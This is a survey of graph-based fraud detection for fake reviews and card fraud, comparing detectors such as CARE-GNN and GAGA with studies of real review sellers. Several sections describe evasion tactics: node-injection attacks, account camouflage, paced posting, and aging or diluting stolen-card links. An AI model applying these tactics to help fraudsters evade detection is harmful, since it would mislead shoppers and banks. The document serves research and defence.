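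If A also writes more convincingly, so that its own value falls to 0.3, the honest neighbours become the most similar ones. The platform then keeps them and discards the accomplices. A's score is 0.2, lower than the 0.375 it would get without neighbour selection. Choosing similar neighbours counters relation camouflage as long as the fraudster's own features still look suspicious, but it can make detection worse when the fraudster uses both kinds of camouflage.

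Trained on 40% of the nodes, CARE-GNN reached an AUC of 0.757 on YelpChi, while the plain GNNs scored between 0.52 and 0.57, little better than guessing. On Amazon it reached 0.897, against about 0.75 for the plain GNNs. But the small classifier, which uses no links, did about as well there as the whole network, so the Amazon result provides little evidence about relation camouflage.

The gain on YelpChi is also smaller when other researchers train the competing models. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) trained several of the same models on the same share of YelpChi before attacking them.

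| Detector | AUC reported by Dou and colleagues | AUC reported by Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.525 | 0.580 |
| GAT | 0.562 | 0.798 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.540 | 0.846 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| PC-GNN | not tested | 0.769 |
| GAGA | not tested | 0.896 |

In the later test, GraphSAGE did slightly better than CARE-GNN. Dou and colleagues had given every model one layer and the same learning rate, while Choi and colleagues used two layers for the plain GNNs and tuned their settings. Choi and colleagues also merged the three relations into one, which removed one of CARE-GNN's advantages. Even so, much of CARE-GNN's lead in the original paper seems to come from poor tuning of the other models. GCN performed close to chance in both tests, as expected of a model that averages a review with its neighbours.

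PC-GNN, a successor to CARE-GNN, also selects neighbours by a learned distance, and it balances the fraudulent and honest examples in training. GAGA, another successor, keeps the misleading neighbours but sorts all neighbours into groups, such as known fraud, known honest and unlabelled, and summarises each group separately. This prevents honest neighbours from diluting the known fraudulent ones, but the detector benefits only if neighbours are labelled. Other successors, including BWGNN and SplitGNN, analyse how features vary across the whole graph, but they can't handle nodes that appear after training.

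### A spammer who wants revenue

The CARE-GNN experiments used unaltered Yelp reviews, and no attacker responded to the detector. A different team with the same lead author trained Nash-Detect, a combination of five detectors, against a changing mixture of attacks so that training included the attacker's response. For these experiments, Dou and colleagues removed all the reviewers whom Yelp's filter had marked as spammers, then added their own fake reviews. The reviews labeled fake are therefore certainly fake, though some fakes that the filter missed may remain among those labeled honest.

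The simulated spammer's goal is to raise the revenue of the businesses that pay. Using earlier estimates from Yelp data, Dou and colleagues calculate the gain for each business as

$$0.035 \times \Delta(\text{average rating}) + 0.036 \times \Delta(\text{average rating from established reviewers})$$

The changes are the differences between ratings before the campaign and ratings after the detector has removed the reviews it identifies as fake. On YelpChi, the spammer had 100 established accounts, chosen from the honest reviewers who behaved least suspiciously, and posted 450 five-star reviews for 30 businesses.

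The spammer can choose among five strategies. Three were described above (using established accounts in sparse surroundings, established accounts chosen at random, or a new account for each review). The other two use the established accounts that look least suspicious, one according to belief propagation and the other according to a detector based on behaviour such as posting patterns. The defender's detectors are two versions of belief propagation (GANG and SpEagle), the spectral detector fBox, FRAUDAR, and a score based on behaviour alone.

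Let $p$ be the probabilities with which the spammer uses the five strategies, and $q$ the weights that the platform gives to the five detectors. The game is

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{v} \max\{0,\ \text{gain for business } v\}$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture. Dou and colleagues look for one by simulating 50 rounds. In each round, the spammer draws strategies and posts reviews, and the platform removes the most suspicious ones. The spammer then becomes more likely to draw strategies that earned more than average, and the platform shifts weight towards detectors that gave high scores to the most costly reviews it missed.

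When spammers aim to raise revenue, a platform that reports catching 80% of fake reviews may have prevented very little of the harm. For four of the five detectors, the spammer's gain barely fell as the share of fake reviews caught rose from 0 to 80%. This is partly because ratings are averaged. Each business received 15 fake reviews, and if the platform removes 12 of them, the remaining three five-star reviews can still raise the average.

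The size of this effect probably depends on a quirk in the formula. If the second term explains why established accounts gained 4.90 on YelpChi and new ones only 0.58, and these totals cover 30 businesses, the average rating from established reviewers rose by

$$\frac{4.90 - 0.58}{30 \times 0.036} = 4.0 \text{ stars}$$

On a scale from one to five, that would be a jump from the lowest rating to the highest. More likely, the formula gives a business zero stars if it has no established reviewers, so a single surviving fake review lifts it from zero to five. Real customers wouldn't respond that way. The general point about averages holds without this quirk, but the advantage of established accounts over new ones may be much smaller than it appears from the figures.

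During training on all three Yelp datasets, Nash-Detect kept the spammer's gain below the largest gain from any pairing of one attack with one detector, which is a modest standard. This result also held when the spammer spread the reviews over 15 days and mixed in four-star ratings. The platform's weights settled mainly on GANG and FRAUDAR, but the spammer's mixture kept fluctuating among the four strategies that use established accounts, so it is unclear how close the two sides came to an equilibrium.

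Nash-Detect lost to FRAUDAR on one dataset (YelpZip) in the test after training, which used new accounts but the same businesses. A mixture learned against one population of accounts may therefore be wrong for another. The training also gives false alarms no penalty, because it assumes that human inspectors will restore every honest review. The guarantee covers only the five strategies in the game, none of which adds reviews purely to shield others.

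### Gangs that add nodes

Choi and colleagues simulate that kind of shielding. A gang that already has several fraudulent nodes in the graph adds new ones, with their own features and links, so that the detector misses the original ones. The attack leaves all existing features and links unchanged. They consider this more feasible than rewriting existing links, which would require privileged access.

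The gang attacks after the detector has been trained. It can't see the detector's internals, but it has the original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model, its own classifier for practice. Earlier attacks of this type mostly added nodes one at a time and gave each the same number of links. With Choi and colleagues' method, MonTi, the gang plans all the added nodes together and can give some more links than others.

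They tested three cases:

- Spam reviews: YelpChi, where a gang is a set of fake reviews by the same author, or of the same product in the same month. The average gang had about five reviews and could add 25 more, with 2,120 links.
- Fake news: 16,488 articles, linked if several of the same Twitter users shared both. A gang is a set of fake articles that one user shared. The average gang had about 12 articles and could add 52, with 2,356 links.
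- Medical insurance fraud: 122,792 claims to an anonymous insurer, whose experts defined the links and helped to define the gangs. The average gang had five or six claims and could add 19, with 130 links.

The table shows the percentage of gang members that each detector missed when the attacker practised on a GCN. The last column gives an estimated attack success rate, which is the rise in the percentage missed divided by the percentage caught before the attack. The true rate would be higher if the attack also exposed some members that the detector had previously missed.

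| Case | Detector | Before attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 37% |
| Spam reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 | 86% |
| Spam reviews | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 2% |
| Fake news | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 | 78% |
| Fake news | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 76% |
| Fake news | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 25% |
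| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 3% |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 4% |
| Insurance | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 14% |

The two detectors that select similar neighbours did badly on reviews and news. An attacker who controls the features of the added nodes can make them resemble the gang members, so that the detector keeps them. GAGA was much harder to evade on both. Choi and colleagues explain that it treats the added nodes as unlabelled and so groups them separately from neighbours with known labels. On insurance claims, no attack had much effect on these three detectors, perhaps because each added claim had only about seven links and its features could take only fixed values.

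The plain GNNs were generally more vulnerable. When the surrogate was the same type as the detector, the share of insurance fraud missed rose from 14% to 61% for GraphSAGE and from 17% to 100% for GAT. On fake news, all three plain GNNs missed more than 92% of gang members after the attack.

Attacks did not always work better when they were developed on the same type of model as the detector. On YelpChi, CARE-GNN missed 55.6% of gang members when the attack was developed on a GCN, but only 31.9% when it was developed on another CARE-GNN. One plausible reason is that CARE-GNN either keeps or discards each neighbour, which gives an attacker little indication of which small change would help, while a GCN responds smoothly. If so, a platform that tests its detector only with attacks developed on similar models could greatly overestimate the detector's resistance.

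Larger gangs benefited more. For fake-news gangs with at most ten members and direct neighbours in total, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48% to 59%, while for those with more than 1,000 it rose from 55% to 99%. But the simulation also let gangs with more neighbours add more nodes, up to a limit, so the extra nodes may explain part of this difference.

The attacks changed the share of other nodes that the detectors misclassified by less than a tenth of a percentage point in every case. Wang and Gong's attacks, by contrast, made honest neighbours look suspicious, and the extra false alarms could have alerted the platform.

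### Could a real gang add these nodes?

An attacker on Yelp could collect the data needed to train a surrogate model. Reviews are public, including the filtered ones, so the labels are visible too. A gang could build roughly the same graph as the researchers and train on it. An insurer's claims are private, so a gang targeting one would need an insider or would have to work from only its own claims.

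Posting the reviews is harder than the simulation assumes. A reviewer chooses an account, a product, a rating and a date, and those choices determine the links. For example, a four-star review of a hotel links to every other four-star review of that hotel, and it can link to reviews of other hotels only if the same account wrote them. MonTi instead chooses about 83 links per added review, one by one, in a graph that no longer records which relation each link belongs to. The number is realistic, since the average review has about twice as many neighbours, but most combinations of 83 links don't correspond to any review that a person could post.

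YelpChi describes each review by 32 hand-designed numbers, and MonTi can set each one to any value within the range found in the data. To carry out the attack, someone would have to write a review, from an account with a suitable history, that produces all 32 values at once.

In a test on the fake-news data, Choi and colleagues copied the features of the added articles from randomly chosen existing ones, so that each set of features belonged to a real article. CARE-GNN still missed 78% of gang members, compared with 89% under the full attack. GAGA missed only 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack and 22% before it. With optimised features but random links, CARE-GNN missed 80% and GAGA 39%. So CARE-GNN's weakness doesn't depend on implausible features, while GAGA's mostly does. Choi and colleagues didn't test copied features and random links together, or repeat the test on Yelp reviews.

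The links in the news case are more realistic, because a gang with many Twitter accounts can share whatever it likes. But sharing a new article along with two existing ones also strengthens the link between the existing ones, which the simulation doesn't allow for. The graph keeps mainly the strongest 5% of links, so a few shares wouldn't create one. In the insurance case, every added node is another medical claim, which needs a patient and a diagnosis and may itself be investigated.

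Choi and colleagues count only whether the detector misses the original gang members, not whether it flags the added reviews. If it flags them and the platform deletes them, the protection disappears. If it doesn't flag them, a gang that can post 25 reviews that pass as honest could post 25 paid ones instead, and has less reason to use them to protect five.

The Yelp results show what these detectors would miss if an attacker could choose links and features freely, so they don't estimate what a gang could achieve by posting reviews. They are still useful for comparing detectors, and GAGA's advantage over PC-GNN on reviews is so large that more realistic restrictions on the attacker seem unlikely to reverse it.

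### Camouflage in the text

All the detectors discussed so far reduce a review's text to a few numbers or ignore it. *CAMERA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the text itself along with the graph. It addresses semantic camouflage, a form of feature camouflage in which fraudsters imitate the language of honest reviewers. A fake complaint, for example, may read like ordinary criticism. Such a review differs little from its neighbours in the graph, so detectors that rely on those differences tend to miss it.

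CAMERA uses no labels. A language model turns each review into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Three components, which Pan and colleagues call experts, then measure how unusual the review is. The graph expert compares it with its neighbours, and the global expert compares it with the average of all reviews. The semantic expert compresses the review and reconstructs it, which works better for common kinds of text than for rare ones. CAMERA weights the three measurements according to the review and its neighbours, and flags the reviews that deviate most. The method assumes that fraud is rare, so that it learns what is normal mostly from honest reviews.

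On the full YelpChi collection of 67,395 reviews, CAMERA reached an AUC of 0.617. Six of the nine methods it was compared with ran out of memory, and the best of the other three scored 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. CAMERA's PR-AUC was 0.185, where a random ranking would get about 0.13. This ranking is too weak for a platform to use as grounds for deleting reviews. CAMERA also had the highest AUC on data from Reddit, Instagram and Amazon's video reviews, but its lead on Reddit was only one percentage point, and two older methods had a better PR-AUC there.

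Most of the improvement seems to come from how the text is represented. When Pan and colleagues replaced the language model with a smaller one, the AUC on YelpChi fell from 0.617 to 0.538, and with simple word counts it fell to 0.399. Removing any one expert lowered the AUC by less than two percentage points. The graph expert alone reached 0.603, but it also works by comparing texts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the links contribute on their own.

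Pan and colleagues infer semantic camouflage from the small differences between fraudulent nodes and their neighbours, which could also arise because many fake reviews are ordinary praise. They did not simulate anyone rewriting reviews to escape CAMERA. The Yelp reviews come from research published in 2013, so they predate the language models that a spammer would use now. CAMERA's settings also vary widely between datasets, with 15 rounds of training on two and 1,200 on another, and a platform without labels would have no direct way to choose among them.

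GAGA's AUC of 0.896 on the smaller version of YelpChi is not directly comparable with CAMERA's 0.617, because GAGA learned from Yelp's decisions before Choi and colleagues tested it against them, whereas CAMERA never saw those decisions. Some of the reviews that CAMERA ranks as suspicious may be fakes that Yelp let through, and each of those counts as an error.

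## What sellers of fake reviews do in practice

Unlike the gangs that Choi and colleagues simulated, which could choose every link they added, real sellers of fake reviews have to find accounts, deliver on time and replace reviews that a platform deletes. Several research teams have interviewed these sellers, joined their groups or collected their accounts. The teams' evidence needs to show whether anyone observed the manipulation, whether it changed the graph, and whether it was meant to mislead a detector. Intent is usually the hardest to establish. For example, a hired reviewer who also praises a favourite restaurant adds the same kind of honest link that a simulated attacker would, but may not be trying to mislead a detector.

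### Paid promoters of Google Play apps

The most direct evidence is in *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*, for which Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 paid app promoters in 2018. Each claimed to control at least 100 accounts and to have completed at least 100 jobs. Another 39 workers disclosed 1,164 of their accounts, which had posted 21,767 reviews. The study therefore has both self-reports and records of actual behavior, though from different workers.

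The interviewees charged between $0.50 and $6 per review, with an average of $2.16. All of them knew that Google deletes fake reviews, and most had habits they believed would prevent deletion.

| Habit | Evidence | Graph signal it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Posting slowly | 16 of the 18 had seen jobs that set a number of reviews per day | Links between reviews of one app in the same period |
| Varying the accounts | 7 of the 18 said they or their recruits chose accounts at random | The number of apps that two accounts share |
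| Using an account only once | 6 of the 18 had done such jobs | All links to other apps through that account |
| Varying the devices | Some allowed only one review of an app per device | Links through a shared device |
| Mixing in unpaid reviews | 7 of the 18 said their recruits also reviewed apps they used themselves | The share of an account's links that are fraudulent |
| Mixing the ratings | 3 of the 18 added some lower ratings | Links between reviews with the same rating |

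Here the answer to all three questions is yes, except that the workers were trying to look normal, and any effect on a graph was a by-product. They wanted to get past Google's filter, and one warned customers that 30 reviews a day could look fake. But Google doesn't publish how its filter works, and the workers' guesses about it differed widely. Most recommended two or three reviews a day, while one recommended up to 40.

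Unpaid reviews posted as deliberate camouflage were less common than in simulations. Eight interviewees said they didn't review other apps as cover, and only one said their team reviewed apps picked at random. Most of the honest links came from hiring real people, who also post reviews of their own.

The disclosed accounts show that many workers take few precautions. Of the 39 workers, 25 had used at least half of their accounts to review the same set of apps. One had used the same 15 accounts to review almost all of 40 apps, mostly in the same order. Rahman and colleagues also found that, for 30 of the workers, at least 75% of the pairs of accounts belonging to the same worker had reviewed an app in common. For 12 workers, every pair had. One worker had 14 accounts, and any two of them had reviewed an average of 78 of the same apps. However, the workers chose which accounts to disclose and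 may have withheld the ones they used most carefully.

Even so, about 90% of the 1,164 accounts were still active roughly a year after the workers had revealed them. More than half of the 120 closed accounts belonged to two workers. This suggests that Google was not closing accounts based on shared apps alone, since that rule would have caught many more. The reviews themselves may not have survived, because Google can delete a review without closing the account. Most interviewees estimated that they lost less than 5% of their reviews, though four said 10% to 20%.

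### Hired reviewers with ordinary lives

For *RacketStore* (2021), Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues paid workers and regular users to install an app that recorded, with their consent, which accounts and apps were on their phones and how they used them. The study covered 803 devices. The workers' devices held 10,310 Gmail accounts, and Google Play was still displaying 217,041 reviews from those accounts. The study didn't count reviews that Google had already removed.

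About 69% of the workers' devices also showed signs of ordinary personal use. Such use produces honest links without any intent to deceive, so a mix of honest and fake links is weak evidence of an attack on a detector. But workers' devices had 29 Gmail accounts on average, while no regular user's device had more than 10. Workers also posted a third of their reviews within a day of installing the app.

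A classifier trained on these differences recognised workers' devices with an F score of 0.95. It needs data that a review site normally lacks, such as how long somebody has used an app. Hernandez and colleagues didn't test it against workers who knew what it measured. Still, the result suggests that an offender who hides one relation may be exposed by another. Posting unpaid reviews, for example, doesn't hide 29 accounts on one phone.

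### Do malware authors buy reviews too?

A high rating can help malware spread. In *Search Rank Fraud and Malware Detection in Google Play*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues built FairPlay, a detector that looks for groups of accounts that reviewed many of the same apps. They started from 15 accounts known to have written paid reviews, in which every pair had reviewed between 60 and 217 of the same apps. They then trained FairPlay on apps with and without paid promotion and ran it on 212 malware apps.

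One version of FairPlay's classifier flagged 75% of the malware apps for search-rank fraud, meaning the use of fake reviews, ratings or installs to climb the search results. Two other versions flagged 61% and 72%. The paper's summary presents the 75% as the share of malware apps that engaged in this fraud, but nobody observed the malware developers buying reviews. All three versions wrongly flagged only 1% to 3% of benign apps in a separate test, so the malware did look much more like promoted apps than benign ones. However, FairPlay also uses the permissions an app requests and complaints about malware in its reviews, either of which could make it flag malware that had no paid promotion. The suspicious groups around malware apps were also smaller and more loosely connected than those around the known promoted apps.

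FairPlay also helped uncover apps that pressured their users into writing positive reviews or installing other apps. Users complained of this in 1,024 reviews of 193 apps. Coerced reviews come from honest people with unrelated histories, so they need not form a dense block in the graph. The developers may have wanted only the ratings, but the resulting links between users and apps are harder to recognise than bought ones.

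Several years later, other promoters were still making little effort to hide. In *Erasing Labor with Labor*, Singh, Arun and colleagues collected 319,198 reviews, posted between November 2021 and April 2022, of 60 apps that pay people to install other apps. They searched for sudden bursts of favourable reviews, examined the 50 most suspicious clusters, and found near-identical reviews in 47 of them. Many were short phrases such as "good app", which honest people write too, so the timing is better evidence than the wording.

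### Experienced accounts on Dianping

The clearest case of sellers deliberately disguising accounts comes from Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants and other local businesses. For *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2018), Zheng, Xue and colleagues joined organisations that sell reviews there, but did not carry out any jobs. They call an experienced account that mixes paid and ordinary reviews an "elite Sybil" account (a Sybil is one of many accounts under common control). Some belonged to genuine users who took occasional paid work. Others were created for fraud, and organisers offered a tutorial on making these look real, which included posting ordinary reviews first.

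Experienced accounts earned more per review. One organisation paid $0.30 for a review from an account with no stars or one star, and $5.98 for one from an account with five or six. Buyers wanted highly rated accounts because readers trust them and Dianping is less likely to delete their reviews.

Ordinary reviews also weaken the similarity measure that Zheng and colleagues used to find groups. Two reviews match if they concern the same business, appear close together in time, and both give one star or both give five. For accounts $u$ and $v$,

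$$\text{similarity} = \frac{(\text{reviews by } u \text{ that match one by } v) + (\text{reviews by } v \text{ that match one by } u)}{\text{all reviews by } u \text{ and } v}$$

Two accounts that have reviewed the same ten businesses and nothing else have a similarity of 20/20, or 1. If each also posts 40 unrelated reviews, the similarity falls to 20/100, or 0.2. The ten shared businesses remain in the graph, and a density detector such as FRAUDAR would still count them.

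The sellers' large supply of accounts was also a defence against density-based detection. Through several organisers, one business had access to about 100,000 elite accounts, and it bought 500 reviews for around $3,000. If organisers picked accounts at random from that pool, two such jobs would share only 500 × 500 / 100,000 = 2.5 accounts on average.

Zheng and colleagues addressed this by starting with regular fake accounts, which are less careful. Their detector finds groups of these accounts, works out when each group was promoting a business, and then looks for other accounts that repeatedly posted during those periods. In 10.5 million reviews, it found 21,871 regular fake accounts and 12,292 elite ones. Dianping had filtered less than 33.7% of the fake reviews. Manual checks supported the detector's classification of 93.8% of the 1,000 most suspicious elite accounts, although the researchers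 had no confessions or payment records for them. They started collecting data from four businesses known to buy reviews, so the sample probably contains a higher proportion of fraud than Dianping as a whole.

### Amazon's review groups

On Amazon, a seller typically asks a reviewer to buy the product, post a five-star review and collect a refund. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) found that sellers of a wide range of products bought reviews this way, through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. Because the purchase is real, the review gets Amazon's "verified purchase" label and the graph includes a genuine payment.

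In *Review Trade*, Zhang, Hao and Wang collected 47,148 posts from such Facebook groups between November 2017 and August 2019. The largest group had more than 40,000 members. In a private group on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, sellers posted pictures of products but withheld the web addresses. Zhang and colleagues explain that an address can carry information about where a visitor came from, so many visitors using the same address could expose the seller. Withholding the address hid from Amazon how the seller and reviewer had met, but it didn't change the review graph, which still linked the reviewer to the product.

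Zhang and colleagues identified 93 of the products from their pictures and linked people who had reviewed the same product. They tested whether an algorithm that divides a graph into communities would keep known paid reviewers together. The algorithm kept 35% of the known links inside a community when it used only pairs who had reviewed more than one product in common. Adding links between people who had posted in the same burst raised this to 81%, and the best combination reached 85%. A group that posted slowly, as many Google Play promoters do, would probably be much harder to find.

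The 85% figure doesn't measure false alarms, which could be serious. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method on older Amazon reviews, the three largest groups it found appeared to be professional critics, who wrote long and fairly balanced reviews.

### Products that share too many reviewers

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that sellers fail to hide in the graph. Research assistants recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews in the Facebook groups, and the researchers compared these with 2,714 competing products from the same search results. These labels are much better than a platform's own filtering decisions because the assistants saw the sellers trying to buy reviews. Some sellers of the competing products may also have bought reviews elsewhere, which would make the detector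 look worse than it is.

He and colleagues linked two products if they had a reviewer in common. The most useful feature was the clustering coefficient, which measures how closely a product's neighbours are linked to each other:

$$C = \frac{\text{linked pairs among the product's neighbours}}{\text{all pairs among the product's neighbours}}$$

In the toy graph where A, B and C each reviewed a kettle, a heater and a fan, the kettle's two neighbours also share reviewers, so the kettle's clustering coefficient is 1. The second most useful feature was eigenvector centrality, which is high for products whose neighbours are well connected. The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

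| Evidence used | AUC | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four network features | 0.890 | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| The best two network features | 0.879 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.874 | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 0.592 | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

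In this study, a classifier using two features derived from links did better than one using a thousand features derived from words, but only slightly better than one using ratings and timing. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the products that had not bought reviews. More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews. If only 5% of a platform's products had, the same classifier would be right about one in five of the products it flagged, which is good enough to choose products for investigation but not to ban sellers automatically.

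He and colleagues argue that sellers can't easily alter these features. An ordinary product draws its reviewers from millions of customers, while a seller who buys reviews depends on the relatively few people who sell them. Those people's work for other sellers creates the incriminating links. A seller can ask for better wording or slower posting, but can't control what else a reviewer has reviewed.

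The argument depends on the size of the reviewer pool. Suppose 1,500 products each buy 50 reviews from reviewers picked at random. If the pool is 16,000 people, the average size of the Facebook groups, each product would share a reviewer with about 217 of the others. The researchers followed about 23 groups. If nobody belonged to more than one, the combined pool would be 368,000 people, and each product would share a reviewer with about 10 others. One large Amazon category has 6.1 million reviewers. If products drew their reviewers from a pool of ordinary customers that size, the average would be below 1. A much larger market would therefore remove most of the suspicious links but still leave products with bought reviews more connected than honest ones. No single seller can enlarge the market alone, which supports the argument that the features are hard to change.

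But nobody in the study was trying to evade this detector. The data reflect what sellers did while Amazon was using its own undisclosed methods, and He and colleagues did not simulate how sellers might respond to the new one. Sellers could respond by paying more for reviewers who rarely take such work, much as app developers pay $8 or $10 for a review from a single-use account. The study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary sellers leave a visible pattern, but weaker evidence that determined sellers could not avoid leaving one.

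He and colleagues saw sellers buying only positive reviews for their own products. But a platform that penalizes products showing the pattern also gives sellers a reason to frame competitors by buying fake reviews for their products. To limit the damage from mistakes, the researchers suggest showing suspected products lower in the search results instead of banning the sellers.

### New rules and removal figures

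The US Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It covers businesses that create, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and allows civil penalties for those who knowingly break it. The agency sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires platforms to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

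The British authority also secured commitments from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon in June 2025 to do more against fake reviews. Amazon's commitments cover "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches one product's good reviews to another product. This changes the graph without adding fake reviews, since the links come from honest customers with ordinary histories. The seller obviously wants a better rating, and may or may not be thinking about a detector.

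Earlier bans mostly moved the trade elsewhere instead of ending it. In 2016 Amazon banned reviews written in exchange for free products, and the groups that Zhang and colleagues studied were thriving afterwards. Tougher penalties could leave fewer willing reviewers, who would be easier to find because each would serve more sellers. The penalties could also push the trade further into private groups, where researchers and regulators see less of it.

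Platforms' own figures don't show which effect is larger. Amazon reported blocking more reviews in 2024 than in 2023, but the increase could be due to more fraud, better detection or a broader definition of "suspected". The company doesn't publish an estimate of the fake reviews it missed.

### Does AI-written text change the graph?

A graph built from records of who reviewed which product, from which account and on which device looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the reviews. But some graphs have links based on wording. The standard Amazon benchmark, for example, connects reviewers who write very similar text. A language model that phrases every review differently would remove many of those links.

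Automation can also change when fake reviews appear. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model, to write Yelp reviews that the statistical detectors of the time could not distinguish from real ones. They noted that a machine can post reviews at a controlled rate, avoiding the bursts that expose hired crowds. That would weaken the links between reviews of the same product posted in the same month. However, their work was a laboratory demonstration, and human promoters already pace their reviews.

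Even before language models improved, a review's text was a weak signal of whether it was fake. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, one of the economists behind the Amazon studies, explains that paid reviewers have a strong financial reason to sound authentic, so detection methods trained on wording don't work well. Better-written fake reviews can still do more harm to shoppers, as the British government's shopping experiment showed.

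Fraudsters also seem to spend only a small part of their money on writing. On Google Play, 63% of the disclosed fake reviews had ten words or fewer. On Dianping, a review from a top-rated account cost twenty times as much as one from a new account, and the organiser or customer sometimes wrote the text anyway. On Amazon, the main expense is usually the refund for the product.

AI is more likely to affect the graph by making cover easier to produce. Where anyone can post a review without buying anything, a language model can give a fake account dozens of plausible ordinary reviews, each of which adds an honest-looking link to the graph. An Amazon account would still need real purchases to build a similar history of verified reviews. The field data above all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can't show whether sellers now produce this kind of cover on a large scale.

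## Card fraud and money laundering: links through shared cards, merchants and accounts

Adding a link to a payment graph means moving money, and the other party may keep it or dispute the payment, whereas a paid reviewer can add an honest-looking link by writing one more review. Card thieves also control only part of a stolen card's history, because the real owner made most of the payments. Launderers have more freedom, since they often control both the sending and the receiving account.

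### What shared merchants, devices and times reveal

Thieves often steal card details in bulk. Visa describes digital skimming, in which criminals plant code on a shop's checkout page to copy the details customers type in. The stolen cards then share a merchant before any fraud takes place.

Suppose owners normally report 1 card in 1,000 as compromised, but report 40 of the 500 cards recently used at one small shop. That is 80 times the usual rate, and the banks can watch or replace the other 460 cards. At a merchant where customers used 2 million cards, about 2,000 would be reported by chance. That number would normally vary by about 45, enough to hide 40 extra cases.

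A thief can't remove the link between a stolen card and a shop where its owner used it, but can let the link grow old. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined card data from two criminal marketplaces and traced 85% to 93% of the accounts to attacks at least 12 months earlier in which criminals had guessed card details by trial and error. Visa interprets the delay as a deliberate wait for monitoring to relax, though slow resale could also explain part of it. Either way, a detector that gives more weight to recent payments would largely ignore such old links.

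Devices can also provide evidence of fraud. A family might use four or five cards on one tablet, but a device that tries hundreds of cards is hard to explain innocently. The payment processor Stripe looks for connections between cards, devices and payments across millions of businesses. According to Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, the company can reverse a payment it has already approved if the device is later connected to a series of disputes. A thief who keeps using a card therefore risks having earlier purchases reversed.

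### From suspicion scores to graph neural networks

APATE, by Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues (2015), was an early system to use these links. *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024) calls it a pioneering study. APATE combined ordinary features, such as how recently, how often and how much a customer had spent, with suspicion scores from a graph of cardholders and merchants. The scores depended on who had paid whom and when.

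A standard way to compute such scores is personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at a card known to be stolen and follows payments at random, from card to merchant to card. At each step there is a fixed chance that the walker returns to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

$$\mathbf{r} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} + \alpha\,P^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

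Here $\mathbf{s}$ sets where the walker starts, $\alpha$ is the chance of continuing, and $P$ gives the chance of moving from each node to each of its neighbours.

In the small payment graph from the beginning, cards 1 and 2 have both paid at the phone shop, card 2 three times, and cards 1 and 3 have both paid at the grocer. If card 2 is stolen and $\alpha$ is 0.8, card 1 scores 0.10 and card 3 scores 0.02. Card 1 scores higher because it shares a merchant with the stolen card. If card 1's visit to the phone shop was long ago and counts for a quarter of a recent one, its score drops to 0.04.

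Busy merchants weaken the evidence much more. If another 96 cards had each paid once at the phone shop, card 1 would score less than 0.005, because the walker would have many more cards to visit. An offender who uses stolen cards at a very large merchant gets this dilution without creating any honest links.

Later systems learned their own features. *CATCHM* (Van Belle, Baesens and De Weerdt, 2022) turned each node's position in the graph into a list of numbers for a classifier. *Semi-supervised Credit Card Fraud Detection via Attribute-Driven Graph Representation* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a GNN called GTAN. Its graph links each payment to earlier ones by the same cardholder, with payments as the nodes. The network learns how much weight to give each earlier payment. It also uses any fraud labels on those payments, but hides a payment's own label during training so that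 it can't copy that label as its prediction.

The data came from commercial partners and contain 1.82 million payments, 90% of them unlabeled. Xiang and colleagues trained on seven months of payments and tested on the next three, August to October 2021. GTAN reached an AUC of 0.762 and an average precision (a measure very close to PR-AUC) of 0.577. PC-GNN had the best average precision of the eight other methods, at 0.449. Choi and colleagues later found PC-GNN easy to evade on Yelp reviews.

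These results don't show how GTAN would perform on all of a bank's payments. Fraud makes up 19% of the labelled payments, compared with about 0.015% of European card payments, so somebody evidently chose suspicious cases to label. Xiang and colleagues say a fraud analysis system uses the method, but they did not simulate an attacker.

GTAN's choice of links would limit an attacker. A thief can't edit the owner's past payments and can add new links only by using the card again, which gives the owner another chance to notice. But this choice also omits useful evidence. If a thief uses 100 stolen cards, the cards' histories stay separate because GTAN doesn't link cards through a shared device or merchant.

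Stripe's newest model uses more of this context, assessing each payment by the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. A payment graph records these connections, but using them doesn't make the model a GNN.

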